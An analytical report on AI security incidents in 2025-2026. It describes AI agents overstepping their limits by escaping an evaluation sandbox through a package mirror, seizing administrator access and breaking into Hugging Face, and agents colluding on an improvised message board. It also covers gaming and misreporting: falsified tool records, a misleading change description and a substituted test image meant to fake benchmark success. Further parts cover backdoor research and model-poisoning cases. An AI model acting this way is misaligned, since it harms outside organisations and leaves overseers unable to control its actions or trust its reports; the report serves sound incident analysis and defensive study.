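One case has been reported outside a laboratory experiment. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model on the repositories, and users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne's source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and confirmation from DeepSeek would make it more convincing. If the account is accurate, one person did this without any access to the company's systems.

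Souly and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied this possibility less. Mercor, a supplier of this kind, has had a breach.

### Detecting a tampered model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes a scanner that looks for three traces a backdoor leaves in a model. A tampered model pays unusual attention to its trigger, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. It also tends to repeat fragments of the poisoned data when prompted with the markers that normally structure a conversation. And it often responds to incomplete versions of the trigger, so the scanner doesn't need the exact phrase.

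Microsoft tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it worked with few false alarms. The company says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write many different pieces of insecure code is harder to find and probably more useful to an attacker.

A later experiment casts some doubt on the scanner's reliance on leaked training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by talking obsessively about a fictional series. The researchers drew 512 text samples from the tampered model. Only one, a question about a Harry Potter title, was related to the backdoor, and that question would not have activated it. The experiment tested the premise on a single backdoor with a broad theme as its trigger, and it did not test Microsoft's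 whole scanner, so the result suggests that the scanner probably misses backdoors like this one, rather than that it fails in general.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *ToxScreen*, building about 800 tampered models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed an auditor who has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. Methods that searched for a trigger by optimising the prompt never found the real one, but found other phrases that broke the model's safety restrictions.

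Trying candidate triggers one by one identified the real trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had included it among the roughly 24,000 candidates, so the test shows that an auditor could recognise the trigger but leaves open whether one would think to try it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also noticed that some tampered models became easier to manipulate in general, which could give an auditor a reason to investigate.

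Adapters may be easier to check than whole models. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple classifier trained to separate tampered adapters from clean ones using 20 statistics about each adapter's weights. It made no mistakes on new adapters for three families of small models, without running them. A cloud service could plausibly use this method to screen every adapter it stores. However, the classifier learned from examples of tampering, so it might miss a method that produces different statistics.

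False alarms are the other difficulty. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested a scanner on 22 models, five of them tampered. The scanner correctly labelled four as backdoored, but it rated the fifth "suspicious", as it did all 17 clean models, so a customer can learn almost nothing from a "suspicious" rating. A laboratory could reasonably use any of these tools to look for problems, but a clean result would be a poor reason to trust a model whose history it did not know.

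### Providers' checks and restrictions

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the customer does not intend it, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. OpenAI therefore tests each fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists 13 categories for these tests, including violence, self-harm instructions and advice on committing crimes. If a model gives too many bad answers in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed.

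Microsoft, which also sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, checks both the training data and the fine-tuned model for harmful content. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a scan that stops a job if the training data contains too much harmful content. After training, an automated system holds simulated conversations with the model to see how often it produces such content. Customers can't change the thresholds. The document covers GPT-4o and GPT-4, so Microsoft may have changed the process for newer models.

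Both companies mainly test for models that have become harmful in ordinary use. These tests can catch accidental damage and crude misuse, but they would miss a backdoor that stays dormant during testing. Souly and colleagues make the same point about standard evaluations. Microsoft also scans the data, which could catch a problem the tests miss, but only if the examples themselves look harmful.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it excluded existing customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop the remaining customers from starting new jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. The closure will remove one way for outsiders to change the weights of OpenAI's models, though OpenAI does not present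 it as a security measure in its notice.

Fine-tuning is still available through other channels. Microsoft introduced fine-tuning of GPT-5 in May 2026 for approved customers, and the software company Tessl reports that Google and Amazon still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini and Claude after OpenAI's announcement. Some of OpenAI's customers may instead switch to models whose weights they can download, and train them with custom jobs on rented machines. Those customers would be responsible for testing the model, and the cloud provider would be running their code.

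## OpenAI's evaluation environment and the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The models themselves wrote the code that crossed the barriers, whereas on SAP's and Google's cloud platforms, security researchers acting as customers had supplied it. Nobody had asked the models to attack anything except the program assigned in each test.

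The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), the METR and Redwood Research investigators who worked on OpenAI's premises, published their findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### Why the safeguards were off

The models were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives a model a piece of software with a known vulnerability and asks it to write a working attack. The model must prove that it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data that the software protects. OpenAI uses tests like this to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

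OpenAI ran the research tests without its production classifiers because those would have blocked the activity it wanted to measure. But the tests lacked other protections too. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, gives a model standing instructions to stay within bounds and has an optional mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before they run. The research tests used much sparser instructions and no reviewer.

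In preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran after the incident, models with Codex's instructions and surrounding software attacked out-of-scope systems less than 1% as often as models without them. OpenAI also estimated that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

The argument for switching off the classifiers seems sound, but it doesn't apply to every safeguard that was missing. Telling a model to leave other people's systems alone should not make it much worse at attacking the assigned program. A monitor that alerts staff without blocking anything would not affect the score. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but had used them mainly on internal coding work. It says the version it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI made that estimate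 knowing what to look for, but it is believable because the models wrote so openly about their cheating.

### Why a sealed sandbox had a package mirror

The models needed to install software for this kind of work, and the package mirror let them do so without contacting public registries directly. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory for the mirror, which it also expected to be more reliable than those registries. Some jobs could browse the web through a separate cache with central controls, and the rules varied by job.

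The mirror had internet access, so a model that could control what the mirror fetched and from where would effectively have internet access too, whatever its sandbox's network settings were. Many sandboxes also shared one mirror and one credential for it. OpenAI meant to keep the agents (running copies of a model, each with its own task and tools) apart from one another, but they could all reach the mirror.

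### Notes in the mirror, April to June

As far as OpenAI can tell, an agent first wrote its own file to the mirror on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the mirror fetch the files and failed, but the attempt left a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and deliberately left a note asking whoever had it to upload a copy.

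Other agents found such notes from 13 May and started leaving their own, so the mirror became a message board. They could do this without hacking anything, using the credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages.

By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated job with browsing access found six Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. The agents used these credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for their own web traffic. OpenAI has found no connection between this and its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face more than six weeks later, in July.

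Around this time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it.

These weeks also affected the model that later led the intrusion, which was in training while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI had trained this research model to be unusually persistent and did not plan to release it. When an agent completed a training task by a forbidden route, the scoring software sometimes rewarded it, which made the behaviour more likely. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned the reward.

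OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing increased over time. A weakness in a maintenance tool therefore probably helped change a model's weights, even though no attacker was trying to.

### Administrator access, an alert and a rebuild

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a flaw in how the mirror renewed credentials that let them turn their ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. They created accounts for themselves and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the mirror.

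The next day, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way to move through the network. On-call staff advised that the run could continue.

The agents continued for another week, until their traffic overwhelmed the mirror late on 4 July. Staff who investigated the outage the next day found an unauthorised account and the add-ons, and realised that someone had administrator access. OpenAI took the mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials and put a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. New jobs no longer received the shared credential, and OpenAI blocked the route that had led to administrator access. It also reported the flaw to JFrog.

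According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although the responders on 27 June had seen it. This may explain why OpenAI seems to have treated the outage mainly as a problem with the mirror's software. It fixed the software and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues report that the new experiments used at least tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days.

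### A new way out

Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt mirror, using a different flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. Later that day they also worked out a new way to leave messages in the mirror.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent reached the internet through the mirror, which the controls allowed it to use.

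Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the incident on his blog, notes that JFrog's next update listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. With that many flaws in one product, fixing only the one the agents had just used was unlikely to contain the agents for long.

The mirror was an awkward way to use the internet, so the agents looked for a better one. They found and took control of a cybersecurity test environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone. The agents used this environment as their base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

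OpenAI and Hugging Face give different times for when the agents gained full control of the machine. OpenAI's first confirmed time is 11:34 on 9 July, while Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives 04:01, from Hugging Face's reconstruction. Hugging Face's time is probably more accurate because the company recovered logs from the machine itself.

### The compromise of Hugging Face

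On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose their own secrets when they processed it. That afternoon, another agent used a different weakness in the same service to run commands on a server.

Hugging Face processes customers' datasets automatically, so it faces much the same problem as a cloud company that runs customers' training jobs. Rapid7, a security company, observes that datasets and the scripts that load them often behave like executable code. The agents had administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters within 13 hours of running their first command.

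Hugging Face described the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and later published a detailed timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. OpenAI and Hugging Face measured the damage differently, but their accounts are broadly compatible.

| | OpenAI's account | Hugging Face's account |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Main compromise from 11 to 13 July | About 17,600 recovered actions from 9 to 13 July, including preparation |
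| Production systems | Agents ran code on 41 dataset workers and fully controlled at least one underlying machine | Intruder moved from a processing worker into several internal clusters |
| Source code | Agents downloaded four private repositories | Intruder reached the source-control systems |
| Customer content | Agents obtained private benchmark data | Intruder accessed five datasets, apparently all related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark |
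| Published software | A code change never reached production | Public models, images and packages showed no tampering |

The code change was potentially the most serious part of the intrusion. On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to modify a private repository and propose the change, which started an automated job on Hugging Face's build system. Wijk and colleagues report that an agent gave the change an innocuous and inaccurate description. If Hugging Face had accepted and published a malicious change, the intrusion could have spread to its users the way the spring's package compromises did. There is no evidence that the agents were trying to do this.

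The agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. They seem to have used this access with some restraint. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent had a key it could have used to delete working servers. It decided not to do so, but continued the intrusion.

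OpenAI had turned off its safeguards for the models that carried out the attack. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, and the company shut the agents out on 13 July. It then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because these contained real attack commands. It had to use GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, instead.

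### Detection and disclosure

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

An alert on 19 July about OpenAI's own network led to the answer. Agents had broken out of the mirror onto the machine it ran on, taken administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud, and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. In one test, a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the mirror and used it to regain administrator access without repeating their work.

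Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own incident response, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

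OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' role seven days after Hugging Face ended the attack. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between the restart on 7 July and the one on 19 July, although its agents spent several of those days attacking another company. Fortune (2026) concluded that OpenAI had apparently not known about the outside attack until Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products. It describes no attempt to copy model weights, but does not say what the 956 secrets could give access to. After the incident, it moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage and began changing their keys, alongside wider changes to how it isolates tests.

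### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe the intrusion as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, as well as about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

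Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the specified vulnerability did not allow an attack. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the right answer to any task. They had read the benchmark's paper and expected a second model to check their transcripts for cheating, so instead of simply submitting the answers, they looked for ways to make a false success appear genuine. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems.

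As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not turned this check on. An agent that submitted a calculated flag would have passed, so the attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary even for cheating.

Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify 100 agents that joined at the busiest time by motive. About 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The tools also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them. The exact split is uncertain, but the conclusion is plausible because agents that could already calculate the flags had little need to steal them.

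The transcripts also show that agents often recognised they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one refused to take part, but this was rare. More than 90% of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack quickly joined it. Some agents took risks that could only benefit others, such as running experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks.

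In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified tool records so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that had run. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than human reviewers, but the false records could also have misled a reviewer who relied on them.

### The substituted test image

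While some agents worked on the route to Hugging Face, others tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack. This effort took place inside OpenAI and did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion.

Each target program runs from an image, a package containing the program and everything it needs. Beginning on 9 July, agents exploited another unknown flaw in the mirror to store their own image under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that later tried to download the trusted image from the mirror could have received the agents' version. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents had built easier-to-attack versions of many targets, including some for tasks that were otherwise impossible.

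The substituted image reached the mirror's cache, but OpenAI found no evidence that any job downloaded or ran it. The agents needed a target to restart and load the new version, so some tried to crash their own targets, knowing that they would probably fail the task if this did not work. The investigators never saw this tactic succeed.

It is unclear how close the agents came to succeeding. OpenAI says a target created or restarted at the right time could have loaded the substitute automatically. Wijk and colleagues think the plan may have been hopeless, because the targets might never have loaded from that part of the mirror. They did not have time to check, and OpenAI knows its own system better, so OpenAI's more worrying account deserves more weight.

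If the substitute had run, an agent could have passed by attacking a program it had made easy to attack. Its transcript might have looked like an honest solution, since the agent would have exploited the specified vulnerability. The score would then have reflected its ability to tamper with a test, which is worrying but is not what ExploitGym measures. Because agents shared the mirror, the substitute could also have raised the scores of agents that had not cheated.

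Inflated scores would probably have led OpenAI to choose stronger safeguards than it needed, which is the safer mistake. But they would also have made comparisons between models unreliable, and OpenAI could not have known which results to discard without finding the substitution. At the US utilities, attackers falsified the displays that operators used to judge the state of their equipment, and a substituted target would have similarly misled the people evaluating a model.

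Success on an impossible task might have exposed the problem, but only if OpenAI knew which tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that about 30% to 40% of the targets, or at least 269 tasks, cannot be exploited as intended. OpenAI counted only 198 tasks that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models had produced correct flags for about 70 or more impossible tasks another way. The scorer would have accepted those flags, so some ExploitGym results may have been wrong even without a substituted image.

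During a live test on 19 July, an agent took over the machine running its assigned challenge and replaced the connections other agents were using to reach it. OpenAI records that agents solved the intended challenge about half an hour later, but any score from that run would be hard to trust.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 cybersecurity test runs from its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had accessed real organisations' systems. Willison (2026) reports that the incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

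These models could reach the internet without escaping a sandbox because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm running the tests, had misunderstood each other and left the environment connected. The models were instructed to break into a practice target but attacked real systems instead. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in all four of its runs and that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. The article suggests that the models believed the information the misconfigured environment gave them about where they were.

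Anthropic later found one more case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into an outside system in January 2026. Anthropic's first search for such cases had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR.

The behaviour occurred in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Many of those runs may never have had a working internet connection, so the rate among models that could reach outside systems may be much higher. At OpenAI, about 700 agents out of at least tens of thousands joined the attack, or a few per cent at most. That rate was higher partly because OpenAI's agents could share discoveries, so one agent's success gave hundreds of others a way in, whereas each of Anthropic's runs had to go wrong separately.

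Irregular had also misconfigured a test environment for OpenAI. The Next Web summarised its earlier coverage as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor", and attributes Anthropic's four incidents to a problem with evaluation suppliers rather than to separate failures by the models.

That explains how the models in those cases got internet access, but not why they then attacked real systems. It does not fit the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was running ExploitGym on its own infrastructure. It also does not fit an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test without cybersecurity safeguards. The model then took unauthorised actions online, which the institute reported on 4 August.

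Confusion about what is real may explain some of the incidents in Irregular's tests, but it does not explain the behaviour of the OpenAI agents that wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

Organisations found the known incidents by searching their records or by chance, and then chose to publish them, so the true number is probably higher.

### Was it an outlier?

OpenAI calls the intrusion an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare and unexpected combination of events. It lists impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals.

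It would have been hard to predict in June that hundreds of agents would organise themselves, assign each other work and sacrifice their own tasks for the group. Even Ajeya Cotra, a METR investigator who has studied AI risk for years, found parts of the incident surprising. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, she called it a "major warning shot".

Others found it less surprising. Before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that he was "not so surprised" that the agents had colluded, since companies increasingly design agents to work together. Dubach points out that the UK AI Security Institute had already documented models cheating in evaluations. Rapid7 argues that a test environment should match the capability of the model inside it, especially when the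 test is meant to find the limits of that capability.

OpenAI's own records are the strongest evidence for the critics. By the end of June, its agents had used the mirror to communicate, reach the internet and gain administrator access, and staff had seen at least some of this. OpenAI had also created two of the conditions in what it calls a rare combination. It had trained the research model to be persistent and given some agents far more time to reason than its products allow. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

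"Outlier" therefore fairly describes the scale of the attack, but not the route. Someone who knew what had happened in May and June could reasonably have expected agents to get out through the mirror again, even without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face.

The independent investigation cannot establish whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, because that question was outside its agreed scope. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. They also mention that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, which makes that part of the behaviour look less unusual.

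Whether the intrusion was foreseeable also affects who should be held responsible for the damage. Schneier, a security expert, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and compares the intrusion to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet. The worm's author was convicted, but prosecutors could show that he meant to access other people's computers. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended its models to enter Hugging Face's systems, so a criminal case would probably be difficult. What staff learned on 27 June could matter much more in a civil claim for negligence.

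## Outside evaluators and vendors: METR and Claude Mythos Preview

The METR staff who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion worked on OpenAI's premises. But outside evaluators often test models from their own offices, so they have to store keys and results that an attacker might want. METR had two security incidents in the spring of 2026. In April, between those incidents, outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview through an Anthropic vendor's systems. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability.

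### What an evaluator holds

Evaluators need more access than customers get. They often test a model without its production classifiers, because someone who stole the model would not keep them. They also want to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which companies usually hide. Evaluators need to start before a model is released, and since GPT-4, OpenAI has given some outside testers early checkpoints.

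Much of this testing happens through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model on the developer's servers. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 this way on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release. Access requires a key, a string of characters that works much like a password. Anyone who has a copy of the key can use it unless the developer restricts it.

METR (2026) sorts what it holds into four classes.

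| Class | Contents | Known exposure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that METR has made public | Not applicable |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models, and keys to those models | An intruder stole one key in March |
| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models or with hidden reasoning, and keys to hidden reasoning, unreleased models or models without production safeguards | Some outputs were within reach in May |
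| Highly sensitive information | Model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents | None |

The list does not include weights, so someone who stole a key from the third class could use an unreleased model until the developer cancelled the key, but would not have a copy of the model. The developer would have no similar remedy if someone stole information from the fourth class, such as a description of how it trains its models.

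METR also holds secrets from several competitors. For a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it non-public information and access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Like the integrators that connect several utilities' controllers, METR is therefore a more attractive target than its size would suggest.

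In February, METR (2026) described how it protected this material. It used code names for unreleased models and told only the researchers directly involved which developer they were working with. It also had a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an auditor checks the design of an organisation's security controls on a particular date but does not test whether they keep working afterwards.

### The stolen key

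In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, which the researcher had deliberately made reachable from the internet behind a Google login. A fault in the application, which the researcher had built largely with AI, silently disabled the login and left the server open for several days.

An intruder found it, got METR's key for public models from one of the agents, and left a way to get back in. METR suspects that the intruder was searching new websites for exposed AI keys, so METR may not have been a deliberate target. The intruder used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

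METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its tests use models heavily, and its staff were used to spurious error messages about usage limits, especially when they tested unreleased models. The internal usage dashboard did not show every user the requests that had hit those limits. METR was also not paying for the credits, so spending had no natural ceiling, and it could not set a limit on that kind of key.

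METR accepts free access and credits from AI companies but no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment probably helps its independence, but because the credits were free, METR received no bill that could have alerted it to the theft. The developer, which METR does not name, had processed all of the stolen requests on its own servers and might have been able to spot the theft too, but METR describes tracing the problem itself and then alerting the company.

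METR is confident that the intruder saw nothing sensitive because the researcher had no access to the third or fourth class. Its own investigation and a separate assessment by its security consultant, Calif, also found no compromise beyond the one key. The researcher's lack of access is the stronger reason because it does not depend on how complete the logs were. The classes stayed separate, so the intruder only got free use of models that anyone could pay to use. The same mistake with a key from the third class could have given the intruder three weeks with a model that had no safeguards.

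METR revoked the researcher's access, shut down the server, replaced the credentials on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also tightened its rules on putting METR's credentials on outside machines, required a security review before researchers put applications online, and added spending alerts where it could. A spending alert would probably have ended the theft within days, and the tighter rules on outside machines would have prevented it if researchers had followed them.

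### The probing campaign

The second incident was more deliberate. In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public services for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff.

Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database query service through the website where it publishes transcripts. The service was supposed to return only public data, but a bug also made unpublished results reachable. Those results should all have come from public models, but the database also contained some outputs from the third class.

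After the tip, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data. It restored the query service a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the bug. METR then took the service down again and paid a reward.

The attackers had tried the query service in passing, before METR knew about the campaign, and did not try it again after METR restored it. METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. METR thinks it highly unlikely that they read the sensitive outputs, because they would have had to exploit the bug, work out which transcripts mattered and download them without causing an error message.

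That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than in March because the sensitive data was accessible this time, so METR has to rely on its records of what the attackers did. METR has since expanded its logging of database queries, which may mean the earlier records had gaps. The independent researcher's discovery also shows that an outsider could find the bug.

METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, so a similar error should no longer expose internal data. It has also hired a security lead, made its credentials expire sooner and started monitoring keys for unusual use. These changes do not directly address the misfiled outputs, and keeping sensitive data separate from ordinary data still depends on people putting each file in the right place.

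METR showed its account to several of the AI companies it works with, made minor wording changes based on their feedback, and published it on 31 August. It had also begun checking whether models had broken out of its own tests, as models had at OpenAI. An initial scan found no evidence that any had hacked outsiders.

### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that outsiders had been using the model since the day it was announced.

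Most of what is publicly known about the incident comes from Bloomberg's reporting. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises that reporting for Fortune. The users were a handful of people in a private chat group, including an Anthropic contractor. They used the contractor's access and guessed where the model was, helped by information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. They had not used the model for cyberattacks, and they still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

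An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's environment. Anthropic did not confirm that anyone got in, or that a contractor or the Mercor data played a part. Bloomberg's account of the route is believable because it requires only a careless setup and someone who already had some access. Its report that the group did no harm is harder to check because it presumably depends on what people in or close to the group were willing to reveal.

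If this description of events is right, guessing the model's location should not have been enough to gain access. A service that checked whether each account had permission to use the model would have refused the group even at the correct address. Similarly, when Google fixed its model-upload flaw that spring, it did not rely on unpredictable names alone.

Nothing in Fortune's article indicates that the group took the model's weights, although the headline says that they "leaked" the model. People who use a model through a vendor send requests to machines they do not control, so the developer can usually record the requests, screen the answers and cut off access. Someone with the weights can run the model elsewhere indefinitely and train away its restrictions.

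Anthropic had restricted access to this model because of its capabilities, so use alone was still a serious problem. Anthropic had used it to find a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla had used a preview version to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. A malicious group could have searched for similar flaws and kept its findings after losing access.

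David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. This is plausible, and it suggests that a short list of approved companies is a weaker limit than it sounds. He also said that China must already have got in, but that is a guess, since the only evidence he offered was how easily the chat group had done it.

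### From remote keys to desks inside the company

After these incidents, the two laboratories gave some evaluators more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what the team publishes. It can, however, require the team to remove certain sensitive information.

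Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations. The other three are Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave, and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside them. OpenAI says that assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

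The access on that list goes well beyond an API key. METR, for instance, will be able to run checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) and read the monitoring records. It is unclear whether any assessor can copy a checkpoint as well as run it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is still narrower than an employee's. Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected evaluations. OpenAI will first screen the staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and they will work on site with devices it provides. Transluce takes no payment. It can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

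These terms would make a repeat of METR's March incident much less likely. If the keys and transcripts stay on machines that the laboratory manages, a researcher has less reason to put them on a personal server, and the laboratory can monitor how people use them. OpenAI similarly requires its suppliers to centrally manage every device that handles its data and to allow extra checks on their staff. The drawback for evaluators is that a company running their computers may also be able to see what they are investigating.

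### The case for letting evaluators in

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. This argument supports deep access more than a quick test before release, because an evaluator who sees only the finished model knows little more about the company's precautions than the public does.

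Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face intrusion and says a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. The dates support this. METR lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day that agents inside OpenAI took administrator control of the package mirror. Even a perfect test of that model alone would have missed both the mirror takeover and the research model that led the attack.

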